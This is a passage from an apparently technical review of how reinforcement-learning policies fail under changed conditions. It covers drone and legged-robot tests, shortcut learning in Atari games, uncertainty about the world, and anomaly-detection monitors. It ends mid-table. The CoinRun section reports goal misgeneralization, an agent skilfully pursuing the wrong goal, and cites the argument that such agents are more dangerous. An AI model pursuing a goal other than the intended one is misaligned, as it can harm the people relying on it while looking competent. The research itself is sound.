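Both limits describe the worst change of a given size, but many changes of that size do no harm. A jammed door can have the maximum distance of 2 and still be harmless if the policy never uses that door. A version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) accounts for this by averaging the change over the states and actions that the policy encounters. A change can also be harmless if it leads to a different state of equal value, or helpful if it leads to a better one. The original lemma is almost uninformative for large changes, since *e* = 2 in the example above gives a limit of 9,900 on a value of 100. It also doesn't show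 how well another policy could do in the new world, which has to be found by experiment.

### Losses in simulation and on real robots

An early benchmark, the Real-World RL Suite (2020), tested practical difficulties such as delay, both alone and in combination. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extended this testing to more than 60 tasks, with disturbances to observations, rewards, actions and the environment. One test added random noise to the actions of a simulated two-legged runner. Performance fell quickly as the noise increased, most steeply for policies trained without noise. Another algorithm did markedly worse when gravity and wind varied, or when the robot's torso and foot changed length. That algorithm kept training while the conditions changed, so the result does not measure how much performance a frozen policy would lose.

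Chen, Hu and colleagues trained policies with 20 algorithms, 14 of them designed for robustness, then froze the policies and tested them under 220 disturbances of several kinds. They used five training runs per algorithm and 20 episodes per condition. On a scale where 100 is a fixed reference score for each task, the robust methods averaged 10.3 points more than the standard ones under the mildest disturbances but only 5.1 points more under the strongest. In a closer study of Hopper and an arm that pushes objects, changes to physics hurt performance more than any other single source of disturbance, including delay. When several sources were combined, two of the strongest robust methods scored less than half of what they had scored undisturbed.

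Some robots are more vulnerable to changes in appearance than to changes in mechanics. When Chen, Hu and colleagues tested the VLA policy π0.5 on inserting a battery into a computer mouse, it kept 95% of its performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33% under the strongest blur. The change in gravity probably had little effect because small errors in an arm's movement do not make it topple, whereas a walking or flying robot has to stay balanced throughout.

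In *MAVEN*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) weakened one rotor of a simulated quadrotor and had it fly 100 random tracks of five waypoints each. A standard policy trained on the healthy drone completed 69% of tracks when the rotor lost 30% of its maximum thrust, 11% at a loss of 45% and none at 60%. Even after a 60% loss, the drone could still fly, but the policy no longer commanded it correctly. The drone's rotors could together lift 3.5 times its weight, so the weakened rotor could still carry 35% of the weight, more than the 25% it needs to carry for hovering.

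A change in weight matters more in one direction than the other. Zhou and colleagues also trained a specialist policy for each of four weights, then flew each policy at all four weights on a track with a sharp turn. The table gives flight times in seconds.

| Training weight | Flown at 260 g | 330 g | 440 g | 550 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260 g | 1.54 | 1.67 | crash | crash |
| 330 g | 2.12 | 1.67 | 1.90 | crash |
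| 440 g | 1.97 | 1.67 | 1.78 | crash |
| 550 g | 3.16 | 2.10 | 2.06 | 2.12 |
| Random, 250–500 g | 2.63 | 2.53 | 1.85 | 3.07 |

The policy trained at 550 g never crashed, but took twice as long as the specialist on the lightest drone. Policies trained on lighter drones crashed when the load was large enough. The last row shows domain randomisation, which varies physical properties during training so that one policy learns to handle them all. It prevented crashes, but the resulting policy was slower than the matching specialist at every weight.

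Tests on a real two-legged robot produced more severe failures. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a 19-kilogram robot with pointed feet, whose policy had trained with loads of up to 3 kilograms and moderate to high friction. With a 15-kilogram load, the robot's body sagged, its steps became irregular, and it failed all five trials. It also failed all five trials on a plastic sheet coated with oil. In simulation, the same training gave a success rate of 3% with the load and 54% on a slippery floor.

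Training on a wider range of conditions did not solve the problem. A policy trained with loads up to 20 kilograms and much lower friction learned to walk on its knees, which kept it stable in every condition. The task required upright walking, so Dai and colleagues counted every run as a failure.

### Policies that infer the new mechanics

Domain randomisation forces the policy to compromise on movements that suit every case, because it does not receive the current load or friction. A policy that could estimate them could adjust its movements to suit them. The best-known method of this kind is rapid motor adaptation (RMA), which Ashish Kumar and colleagues introduced for legged robots in 2021.

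Training takes place in a simulator that varies load, friction and other properties. An encoder network compresses their true values into a short list of numbers, *z*, and the policy learns to act on *z* together with its observation. A real robot has no access to the true values, so another network, *f*, learns to estimate *z* from recent sensor readings and actions. On the robot, the calculation at each step is

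*ẑ*ₜ = *f*(recent observations and actions), then *a*ₜ ~ π(*a* | *o*ₜ, *ẑ*ₜ).

The weights of both networks stay fixed after training, and only the estimate changes. The method can respond to changed mechanics because a history, unlike a single observation, contains commands along with their results.

Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, tested a similar design that estimates the robot's joint limits and body mass directly. They ran ten trials per condition on a real 15.7-kilogram four-legged robot, with each change in place from the start. For comparison, they gave the same policy a fixed description of the unmodified robot.

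| Change | Success with fixed description | Success with estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One leg limited to 10% of its normal joint range | 0% | 30% |
| One leg limited to 30% of its normal joint range | 20% | 80% |
| 2.5 kg load | 30% | 70% |
| 5 kg load | 0% | 50% |

The estimates helped in all four conditions but did not make the robot reliable. Training had included loads of up to 7 kilograms, so an unfamiliar weight cannot explain the failures at 5 kilograms. In further runs, the change happened while the robot was walking, and the estimate settled within about 0.4 seconds. The robot then used its restricted leg as a crutch, keeping that foot on the ground. If a robot fell before the estimate settled, the estimate would not help.

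*LLA-MPPI* (2026) describes a controller that compares a robot's recent motion with 10,000 simulated combinations of slope and friction. Its friction estimates were least accurate when it used a very short or very long history of that motion. A short history contains too much sensor noise, and a long one still includes movements from before the change.

The drone in Zhou and colleagues' experiments estimates its mechanics from recent transitions. On the track with the sharp turn, its single policy finished within 0.02 seconds of the matching specialist at all four weights, including 550 g, which was outside its training range. It also completed nearly all tracks with thrust losses of up to 45%. At a 60% loss, beyond the 50% maximum in training, it completed just over 70% of tracks. The policy trained by domain randomisation completed above 96% at a 45% loss but only 31% at a 60% loss. Estimating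 its mechanics let the drone handle a wider range of faults, but its performance still declined outside the trained range.

Some policies cope with conditions much further from their training. *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports successful flight in winds of 10 metres per second, five times the maximum in training. The policy in *RAPTOR* (2025) flew a drone with four different propellers, although it had never trained with mismatched ones. These policies may have coped because wind and mismatched propellers affect the drone through forces and torques, which other variations in training also alter. Failures of a different kind are harder to prepare for. *FT-WBC* (2026), which reviews work on legged robots with damaged joints, concludes that training on a fixed list of faults does not fully prepare a robot for faults outside it.

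Performance also varies within the trained range. In Dai and colleagues' simulations, RMA succeeded 70% of the time with the 15-kilogram load and 95% on the slippery floor, both of which its training had covered. Success with the load had a spread of about 26 percentage points across three training runs. *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports 95% success for a newer estimator on simulated rotor faults, compared with 86% for existing adaptation methods.

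Older techniques sometimes outperform learned estimators. *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (2026) compares two versions of a controller on a small real drone, one with RMA and one with a conventional estimator of outside forces. RMA gave slightly smaller position errors in changing wind and with a hanging load, but a larger error (8.6 centimetres against 7.1) when the drone flew repeatedly over a box that disturbed the air beneath it. The disturbance from the box also switched on and off most abruptly, which may explain the larger error, but one average per condition is too little evidence to establish the cause.

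An estimate can also be wrong without warning. Dai and colleagues tried a method that fits two numbers, added mass and friction, to recorded movements and then trains a policy for the fitted values. It had 96% success with the heavy load. On the slippery floor, it estimated the friction coefficient at 0.89 when the true value was 0.25, and the resulting policy failed every test. RMA's estimator likewise produces an output for any history, even when no combination of mechanics from training would explain the robot's movements.

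## Why are these failures hard to foresee?

Most of the policies in the last two sections did well before their conditions changed, and their ordinary scores did not predict how much their performance would drop. These scores also don't reliably predict which policy will do best after a change. In the LIBERO-Plus comparison, RIPT-VLA had the highest success rate under unchanged conditions, but π0.5 did better when the camera, starting pose, lighting or image noise changed.

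A policy can earn a high score even if it relies on a coincidence that holds only in training or has learned to pursue something other than the intended goal. Training on a limited number of situations also leaves some facts about new ones undetermined. Engineers can test only for changes that they or their software can generate.

### Shortcuts that score as well as sound strategies

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The opponent's paddle is programmed to follow the ball constantly, so the two are usually at about the same height. An agent can therefore position its own paddle by watching either the ball or the opponent. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents trained on the game's images relied on the opponent. When the researchers made the opponent's paddle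 invisible but let it keep playing, the agents failed to catch the ball.

The training algorithm could not rule this out. If the two heights always matched in training, a policy that used the ball's height and one that used the opponent's height would choose the same actions and earn the same return. The algorithm adjusts the policy only according to return, so it would not favor either one. Which height the policy used would then depend on which pattern the network learns more easily, and the opponent's paddle may be easier to learn from because it is larger than the ball. Relying on a pattern that happens to hold in training is called shortcut learning.

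Looking inside the agent did not make the failure easy to foresee either. An importance map marks the parts of an image that most affected the agent's choice of action. For these Pong agents, the maps highlighted both paddles and the ball, roughly as one would expect from a player who follows the ball and aims past the opponent. The maps show that the opponent's paddle matters but not how the agent uses its position. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a more detailed method, measuring attention to labelled objects in the game, but still pairs these measurements with direct tests, in which ten agents per algorithm play Breakout with recoloured bricks after every million training steps.

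Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues also built an agent whose decisions a person can read. It starts from a list of objects and their positions, computes relations such as the distance between two objects, and chooses an action with a decision tree. An expert can delete any relation that should not matter. Deleting the distance between the two paddles made the agent rely on the ball and corrected the fault. On nine Atari games, these agents scored about as well as or better than ordinary deep networks. But the list of objects came from software that reads the game's memory, and the expert has to recognise a shortcut before removing it.

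### Easier games, lower scores

Pong is one of many games in which a small change exposes a shortcut. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) present *HackAtari*, a toolkit that alters values in an Atari game's memory while the game runs, with 50 variations on 16 games. They trained agents with PPO on the original games and tested them on altered ones, and also trained separate agents directly on the altered games. For comparison, at least three people practised on each original game and then played both versions. The table gives average scores.

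| Game and change | Agent, original | Same agent, altered game | Agent trained on altered game | People, original | People, altered game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Freeway: all cars at the same speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
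| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Boxing: only one arm works | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Space Invaders: no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks stay still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |

The agents' scores fell in every case, while people's scores rose in all but Boxing. Some of the contrasts are weaker than this suggests. In Pong, the agent's score fell from far above the human players' scores to about the same level, and the players' improvement was much smaller than the variation between them.

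The zeros in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong also need a different explanation. In Kangaroo, the player's goal according to the manual is to rescue a joey, but punching monkeys earns about 4.5 times as many points, so agents learn to punch monkeys. Removing the monkeys removes those points. Agents trained without enemies also scored zero, as did random play, probably because they never reached the joey by chance and so had no reward to learn from. A zero here reflects how hard it is to find a reward more than how well a policy copes with change.

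Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) later compared agents with a larger group of people in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They trained agents on original Atari games and tested them on variations that most people find no harder. Agents trained with IMPALA, an algorithm that learns from many copies of a game running in parallel, lost more than half their performance on 10 of 15 games, while people improved on 13. The paper gives the number of participants as both 128 and 134, a difference too small to matter to the comparison. Its appendix supports 128, the number who remained after exclusions from the 160 who finished, and does not explain 134.

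The study also included object-centred agents, which work from the objects in a scene instead of raw pixels. They coped with changes of colour but not with changes of gameplay. Recolouring the cars hardly affects such an agent because their positions stay the same. But the Pong shortcut depends only on positions, so an agent that receives the opponent's exact height can use it just as well as one that sees pixels.

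The most recent test gave similar results. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games to run quickly on graphics processors and tested PPO agents on altered versions of 15 of them. Scores fell under most modifications, including simplifications, and rarely rose. On several games, changing only the objects' appearance broke an agent that plays from pixels. Delfosse and colleagues caution that some modifications alter the objective, the difficulty or the best strategy, so a lower score does not always mean that the agent failed to generalise.

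One could object that these agents were not trained to generalise. An original Atari game never changes its colours or rules, so training does not penalise a policy that fits only that version. People, by contrast, bring years of experience with balls, ladders and traffic. Results from agents trained on the altered games support this objection. In seven of the nine cases in the table, they scored close to or above what agents achieved on the original game. The same kind of network and algorithm can therefore learn the altered game, so the drops in score do not show a limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

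The objection is less reassuring for someone about to deploy a frozen policy, because that policy will face the altered game without the extra training. Its score on the original game does not show which alterations will hurt it. An engineer could add the right variation to the training, but only by anticipating it.

### A capable agent with the wrong goal

An agent can still learn a shortcut from varied training if the shortcut works in every variation. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent earns its reward by collecting a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. A program generates levels with different layouts and appearances, but by default the agent starts at the left end and the coin is at the right end. An agent that learns to get to the end of the level therefore earns the same reward in training as one that learns to get the coin.

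*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used this game to show that an agent can keep its abilities outside its training conditions but pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the experiment was repeated with the coin in the middle of the level, the agent still went to the end and typically ignored the coin. The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. In Kangaroo, by contrast, the reward itself favoured punching monkeys over rescuing the joey.

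A success rate can make this kind of failure look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps and then collected the coin in 59.13% of altered levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent heading for the end of a level will often run into the coin by accident, so the small advantage could come just from being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

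Researchers have since found two ways to correct the behaviour in CoinRun. In the 2022 experiments, agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level later collected coins placed anywhere in it. Heading for the end no longer guaranteed a coin, so training began to favour agents that looked for it. In the 2023 work, an agent continued learning on altered levels without being told about rewards there, and it went back for a coin where the standard agent stayed stuck. Both corrections depend on levels that separate the coin from the end, and the engineers who supplied those levels already knew what had gone wrong. The second also requires the agent to keep learning, so it cannot be used with a frozen policy.

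Engineers need to know whether an agent has become incompetent or is competently pursuing the wrong goal, because the remedies differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls the first capability misgeneralisation and the second goal misgeneralisation. It considers an agent that plans using a learned model of transitions and a learned model of reward. A better transition model should make the agent more competent in new conditions, but if the reward model is biased, the agent will also plan more competently towards the wrong goal. Similarly, better control would help a walking robot that falls on ice, but it would not correct the CoinRun agent's goal, so that agent would still run past the coin.

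An incompetent agent often fails in ways that limit the harm, such as stopping or falling over. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* argues that a capable agent with the wrong goal may be more dangerous, because it can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. It is also harder to spot, since its movements remain skilful. CoinRun is too simple to indicate how often agents fail this way in practice. It is also not always clear whether an agent is incompetent or has the wrong goal. The Pong agent with a motionless opponent looks incompetent if its goal is to return the ball, but competent if its goal is to line up with the other paddle.

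### Uncertainty about which world the agent is in

An agent with the right goal and a complete view of its surroundings can still fail in a new situation because its training did not determine what the things it sees will mean there. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) illustrates this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters.

To find the otters, the robot can look through the windows of each enclosure, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that marks the otter enclosure. After enough practice in the training zoos, it reads their maps perfectly, so training favours the map. Suppose it reads only 80% of new maps correctly. In a new zoo, it will still use the map, even though looking through the windows would succeed more often. The new map also marks the otter enclosure, but the robot hasn't learned a reliable rule for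 reading it.

Ghosh and colleagues make the argument precisely with probabilities over possible worlds. Let *D* be everything the agent could learn from its training situations, and let *M* be a decision process that is consistent with *D*. Many such processes may exist, and they agree about the training situations but differ about new ones. Each has a probability *P*(*M* | *D*), which combines the training evidence with a prior belief about which worlds are likely. If that prior is correct, the expected return of a policy π after training is

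Σ *P*(*M* | *D*) *J*_M(π),

where *J*_M(π) is the return of π in world *M* and the sum runs over all the possible worlds. This is the same as the return in a game that begins by drawing one world at random and never tells the agent which one it drew. Such a game is a partially observable decision process, even if the agent can observe the whole state within each world. Ghosh and colleagues call it the epistemic POMDP, because the hidden part is what the agent does not know about the world.

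The best policy for this game can differ greatly from the best policy in training. Ghosh and colleagues tested an agent that has to name the item of clothing in a picture. The agent loses 1 point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing about the same picture until it is right. They trained it with DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action and picks the one with the highest value. On new pictures, when the agent's first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess at every later step, much like the agent that keeps trying the yellow key that no longer works. Variants that guessed at random after a mistake, or tried the remaining labels in order, did as well as DQN in training and better on new pictures.

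Repeating a failed guess can add many errors. Suppose the evidence makes "shirt" 80% likely and "coat" 20% likely. An agent that guesses "shirt" and then, if that fails, "coat" makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average. With a limit of 20 guesses, an agent that always guesses "shirt" makes 4 wrong guesses on average, because it gets all 20 wrong whenever the answer is "coat".

An agent without memory cannot work through the labels, but it can vary its guesses. If it chooses label *i* with probability *q*ᵢ, it makes on average 1/*q*ᵢ − 1 wrong guesses when *i* is correct. With *p*ᵢ as the chance that *i* is correct, its average cost is

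Σ *p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ − 1.

This is smallest when each *q*ᵢ is proportional to the square root of *p*ᵢ. In the example, the agent should say "shirt" two-thirds of the time and "coat" one-third, which means it makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average. In training, where the agent knows every label, hedging like this would only lower its score.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that the gap between the two kinds of policy can be arbitrarily large, and that the best policy under uncertainty may take actions that are not the best in any of the possible worlds. Looking through windows is an example, because reading the map correctly would work better in each zoo. Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere does not solve the problem in general, because an agent should explore only where it is uncertain.

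One possible remedy is to train four linked policies, each on a different random selection of the training levels. Each policy is penalised for differing from a combination of all four, which still allows any action that at least one of them favours. The method was tested on games from Procgen, a benchmark with program-generated levels. After training on 200 levels, it beat PPO on new levels in three of the four games and matched it in the fourth. In the game Maze, an ensemble without the penalty also beat PPO, though by less, so some of the gain came from using several policies. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell as training continued and ended below that of the untrained policy.

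Training an agent in more situations does not always improve it, although doing so should reduce the uncertainty. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports tests of Director, an agent that learns a model of the world and trains its policy entirely on trajectories that the model predicts. Director generalised poorly, and adding training environments had little effect. The paper suggests that this was because its world model was not accurate enough in the new environments.

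The argument applies even without a sudden change. Policies did worse on new Procgen levels, although the same program generated the training levels. The argument also helps explain why the robots that estimated their load or friction from recent movements did better than those with a fixed description, since a history of actions and results helps a robot identify which world it is in. But the return formula applies only if the prior gave the new world some probability. If the prior gives no weight to worlds in which the yellow key stops working, even the best policy under that prior need not handle them.

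### Changes that nobody listed

Perturbations can combine in too many ways for engineers to test them all. LIBERO-MOR had 66 conditions, covering 22 kinds of perturbation at three strengths. Testing every pair at all strengths, with the same 200 runs per condition, would take 2,079 conditions and 415,800 runs per policy. Groups of three would add another 41,580 conditions. Engineers cannot safely skip the combinations, because they often do more damage than the separate changes suggest. Even testing all of these combinations would miss any kind of perturbation that nobody had thought to include.

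The usual reply is that engineers can generate many variations automatically, either to train the policy or to look for its weaknesses, instead of listing every change individually.

Domain randomisation does this in the simulator. Before each training episode, the software draws new values for properties such as friction, mass or surface texture from ranges that the engineers have chosen. If ξ stands for one set of values and *p*(ξ) for its probability, training maximises the average return

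Σ *p*(ξ) *J*_ξ(π).

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the method may help because the policy is not given ξ and so trains under uncertainty about its environment, though not necessarily the uncertainty it will face later.

Average return gives little weight to rare conditions. If returns are similar across conditions, a policy that fails completely in a condition that makes up 1% of the draws loses at most about 1% of the return it could have earned. Training may therefore produce a policy that fails in that condition but earns slightly more in others. Wider ranges of training conditions can also lead to unwanted solutions, like the two-legged robot that learned to walk on its knees.

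The benefit of varying a property in training often extends somewhat beyond the chosen range. Agents that trained with coins in the last fifth of a level found them anywhere, and one drone controller flew in winds far stronger than any in its training. But in the rotor-fault tests, the drone policy trained by domain randomisation failed on most tracks once the loss of thrust exceeded its training range. Each of these tests changed something that training had already varied, or something that affects the agent in a similar way. Training that holds a property constant, such as which key opens the door, does not prepare the policy in this way for a change in that property.

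Data augmentation changes the images an agent learns from instead of the simulated world. The software crops, shifts or recolours each image, while the correct action stays the same. Two methods from 2020 and 2021, RAD and DrQ, made this common in reinforcement learning. It takes little computation and works with recorded data, but it addresses only changes in appearance, so editing a picture of a door does not teach the agent what happens when the lock fails.

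Engineers must also know which visual details are irrelevant. Colour does not matter in Pong, but in Ms. Pac-Man it distinguishes vulnerable ghosts from dangerous ones, so an agent trained to ignore colour would miss information it needs. Training robots on varied data has a similar limit, since retraining on the LIBERO-Plus conditions helped greatly when the camera was moved but little when the robot started in a new pose.

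Automated failure search looks for bad conditions in a policy that has already been trained. Random tests are a poor way to find rare failures. If a policy fails in one condition out of 10,000, then 1,000 random tests will miss that condition about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). A search program instead tries to find

the ξ within the allowed ranges that makes *J*_ξ(π) smallest.

A search for failures can begin with a varied set of conditions, keep those with the lowest returns, alter them slightly and test again. This works well when similar conditions give warning signs, as when a robot wobbles at one level of friction and falls at the next. It works less well when a failure depends on one exact combination and similar conditions look normal. One search found a winning strategy against the Go program KataGo that ordinary testing had missed, although it searched over an opponent's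 moves rather than physical conditions.

Faster simulators shorten both training and the search for shortcuts. With JAXtari, a PPO agent can train for 100 million steps on a single graphics processor in under an hour from pixels, or in under 17 minutes from lists of objects. Delfosse and colleagues say this cuts a search for new shortcuts from several days to one working session. They also propose randomising the games' rules and appearance during training, but their robustness results come from agents trained on the unmodified games, so those results do not show how much randomisation would help.

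The changes that software can produce depend on how it is built, not how fast it runs. HackAtari alters values in a game's memory, so it can remove the monkeys from Kangaroo but cannot move the ladders, whose positions are not stored there. JAXtari can move the ladders because its programmers rewrote the game's logic, but someone still has to write that modification. Likewise, a search over friction and mass will never find a broken lock, because no setting of friction and mass describes one.

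Even an anticipated change may differ from its simulated version. For example, a two-legged robot failed more often on a real oily sheet than on a simulated slippery floor.

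## Which measurements can reveal a change?

Engineers fit a monitor to recordings of the agent under normal conditions, so unlike tests before deployment, it doesn't need a list of possible changes. During deployment, it computes an anomaly score at each step, which should be higher the less the step resembles the recordings. The changes a monitor can detect depend on what it measures. Researchers usually compare scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every abnormal step scores higher than every normal one.

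### Unusual observations

The simplest scores measure how far a single observation lies from the recorded ones. The Mahalanobis distance of an observation *x* is

*z* = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ),

where μ is the average nominal observation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each variable varies and which ones vary together. With one variable, *z* is the squared number of standard deviations from the average. If an elbow joint averages 40 degrees with a standard deviation of 5, a reading of 60 has a score of 16.

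This works well if the nominal observations form one roughly elliptical cloud. Suppose instead that the elbow was always near 20 or 60 degrees in training. A reading of 40 would then be unprecedented, but it would score 0 because it equals the average. Kernel density estimation avoids this problem by placing a small bump, *K*, on each of the *n* recorded observations and adding up the bumps:

*p̂*(*x*) = (1/(*nhᵈ*)) Σ *K*((*x* − *x*ᵢ)/*h*).

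Here *h* is the width of the bumps and *d* is the number of variables. The score is −log *p̂*(*x*), which is high when few recorded observations lie near *x*.

Density becomes hard to estimate as the number of variables grows. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the agent observes six continuous quantities (position, velocity, tilt and rotation) and whether each leg touches the ground. Dividing each of the six quantities into ten ranges gives a million combinations. Mittag and colleagues fitted their benchmark's detectors on thirty episodes of at most 500 steps each, or at most 15,000 observations in total.

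A third score uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which *f* compresses an observation *x* and *g* rebuilds it. The score is the reconstruction error, ‖*x* − *g*(*f*(*x*))‖². Training on nominal observations should make this error small for familiar inputs and large for unfamiliar ones, but Mittag and colleagues note that a powerful autoencoder sometimes rebuilds unfamiliar inputs accurately too.

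These scores should catch a darkened camera image or a failed sensor, but they will probably miss a change that leaves every observation plausible on its own. For example, if a camera feed starts to arrive half a second late, each image still looks normal.

Density scores can also be high for rare but normal moments. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) tested density scores on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and Pusher, in which an arm pushes an object. In both tasks, the agent first moves into position and then stays nearly still. Observations from the short opening phase are rare in the recordings, so they scored higher than observations made after a slight fault. A simple Gaussian density score had an AUROC of only 0.27 on CartPole and 0.23 on Pusher, well below the 0.5 expected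 by chance.

### Transitions that do not match the action

A dynamics model predicts the next state, *ŝ′*, from the current state and action. Its prediction error, ‖*s′* − *ŝ′*‖², where *s′* is the observed next state, can reveal a change in mechanics even when the current and next states are both ordinary.

This Lunar Lander example uses invented numbers and only the vertical velocity. The lander is descending with a velocity of −0.50. In one step, gravity lowers the velocity by 0.03 and the main engine raises it by 0.08, so firing the engine should bring it to −0.45. If a fault has halved the engine's thrust, the engine adds only 0.04, and the velocity becomes −0.49.

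In nominal landings, the velocity averages −0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.20, so −0.49 is unremarkable. But the dynamics model predicted −0.45, and this error of 0.04 is eight times its typical error of 0.005. The table compares this step with one in which the engine works properly and the model's error is ordinary.

| Invented example | Full thrust | Half thrust |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity after the step | −0.447 | −0.490 |
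| Squared distance from the average, in standard deviations | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Squared prediction error, in typical errors | 0.4 | 64 |
| Squared disagreement among five models, in typical errors | 0.08 | 0.08 |

A density or reconstruction score would also stay low, because the lander often descends at this speed. The calculation requires the model to receive the action the policy commanded. If the log instead recorded the weaker thrust the engine delivered, a model trained on delivered thrust could predict −0.49 correctly, and the error would stay small.

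The last row of the table is a different score. Engineers can train *M* dynamics models on different random selections of the data and measure how much their predictions vary:

(1/*M*) Σ ‖*ŝ*⁽ᵐ⁾ − *s̄*‖²,

where *s̄* is the average prediction. The models should agree where they had plenty of data and disagree elsewhere. Disagreement does not depend on what happens next, so it is the same for a healthy engine and a weak one. It should rise only if the fault later brings the lander into states that were rare in training.

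Prediction error has the opposite weakness, as it can miss a move into unfamiliar states and actions when every transition is still predictable. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) describes this case. A lander that starts far outside its usual area could be an example if its engines work normally. A distance score over states and actions should detect this kind of change.

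A large prediction error can also mean that a normal event is hard to predict, such as a leg touching the ground. Mittag and colleagues therefore compare each error with those at the same step of nominal episodes. If *e*ₜ is the negative log probability that the model gave to the observed transition, they calculate

|*e*ₜ − μ(*t*)| / σ(*t*),

where μ(*t*) and σ(*t*) are the nominal average and standard deviation at step *t*, and then average the result over the last 20 steps. They had originally combined this with a second model that predicts backwards from the next state to the previous one. In their tests, the second model brought no measurable benefit, so they recommend the forward model alone. The correction for time suits tasks whose episodes follow a similar course. It is harder to apply to an agent that runs continuously.

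### Two monitors built on prediction error

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, used a network that predicts a range of possible next observations, because in a task that involves chance, a single best guess would often be wrong even when nothing has changed. They adapted the network from *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which used the same idea to predict the range of possible returns.

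The network receives a number *u* between 0 and 1 and outputs the value that the next reading should fall below with probability *u*. An input of 0.5 gives the median, and an input of 0.9 gives a value that the reading should exceed only one time in ten. Choosing *u* at random produces a random sample from the predicted distribution. The network also has a memory of earlier observations, but it does not receive the agent's actions, so it can only learn their effects indirectly, from how observations usually develop under the fixed policy.

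Danesh and Fern trained five such networks for each variable and drew eight samples from each. The anomaly score is the average distance between the 40 samples and the actual observation:

*A*ₜ = (1/40) Σ |*o*ₜ − *ô*ₜ⁽ⁱ⁾|,

with the differences added up over all variables. They tested it on seven simulated tasks, training on 10,000 nominal runs per task. In the test runs, one of eight changes began at a random moment. Four affected the sensors, and four affected the mechanics, such as wind or stronger gravity. The changes were mild enough that the agent did not fail immediately, since a crash is easy to detect. Even so, altering the engines' power in Lunar Lander reduced the average reward from 213.5 to 81.0.

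For predictions one step ahead, AUROC was at least 0.98 for sensor faults on six of the seven tasks, but only 0.78 to 0.87 for changed mechanics. On Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, replacing the monitor's memory with a fixed window of recent observations lowered the overall AUROC from 0.89 to 0.78. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead helped detect slow sensor drift, but the monitor must then wait that many steps to check each prediction. With the alarm rule that Danesh and Fern chose, the average delay was 3 to 7 steps, but the monitor also raised false alarms on 7 to 17% of nominal steps.

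The exact AUROC values are uncertain. On Acrobot, the paper's averages of 1.00 for sensor faults and 0.83 for changed mechanics imply 0.92 overall, not 0.89. Haider and colleagues also could not reproduce the published results.

Haider and colleagues' own monitor, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), does receive the action. It has five networks, each trained on a different random selection of the recorded transitions. Each network predicts an average and a variance for every variable of the next state. The monitor draws 200 possible next states from each network's prediction and compares all 1,000 with the state that actually followed. The score is the error of the closest one:

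*z*ₜ = min (1/*d*) ‖*s*ₜ₊₁ − *ŝ*ₜ₊₁⁽ⁱ⁾‖²,

where *d* is the number of state variables. Taking the minimum means that a transition counts as normal if any sample comes close to it, so the score stays low when several outcomes were possible and one of them occurred. With enough samples, one would eventually land near almost any outcome and the score would stop working, but Haider and colleagues did not observe this with 1,000.

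PEDM was tested on four simulated robots: CartPole, Pusher, HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) and Reacher (an arm that moves to a target). The faults changed the robot's mass, altered its actions or applied a force to its body. The table shows average AUROC under severe faults.

| Score | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian density of observations | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
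| Distance to the nearest recorded transitions | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
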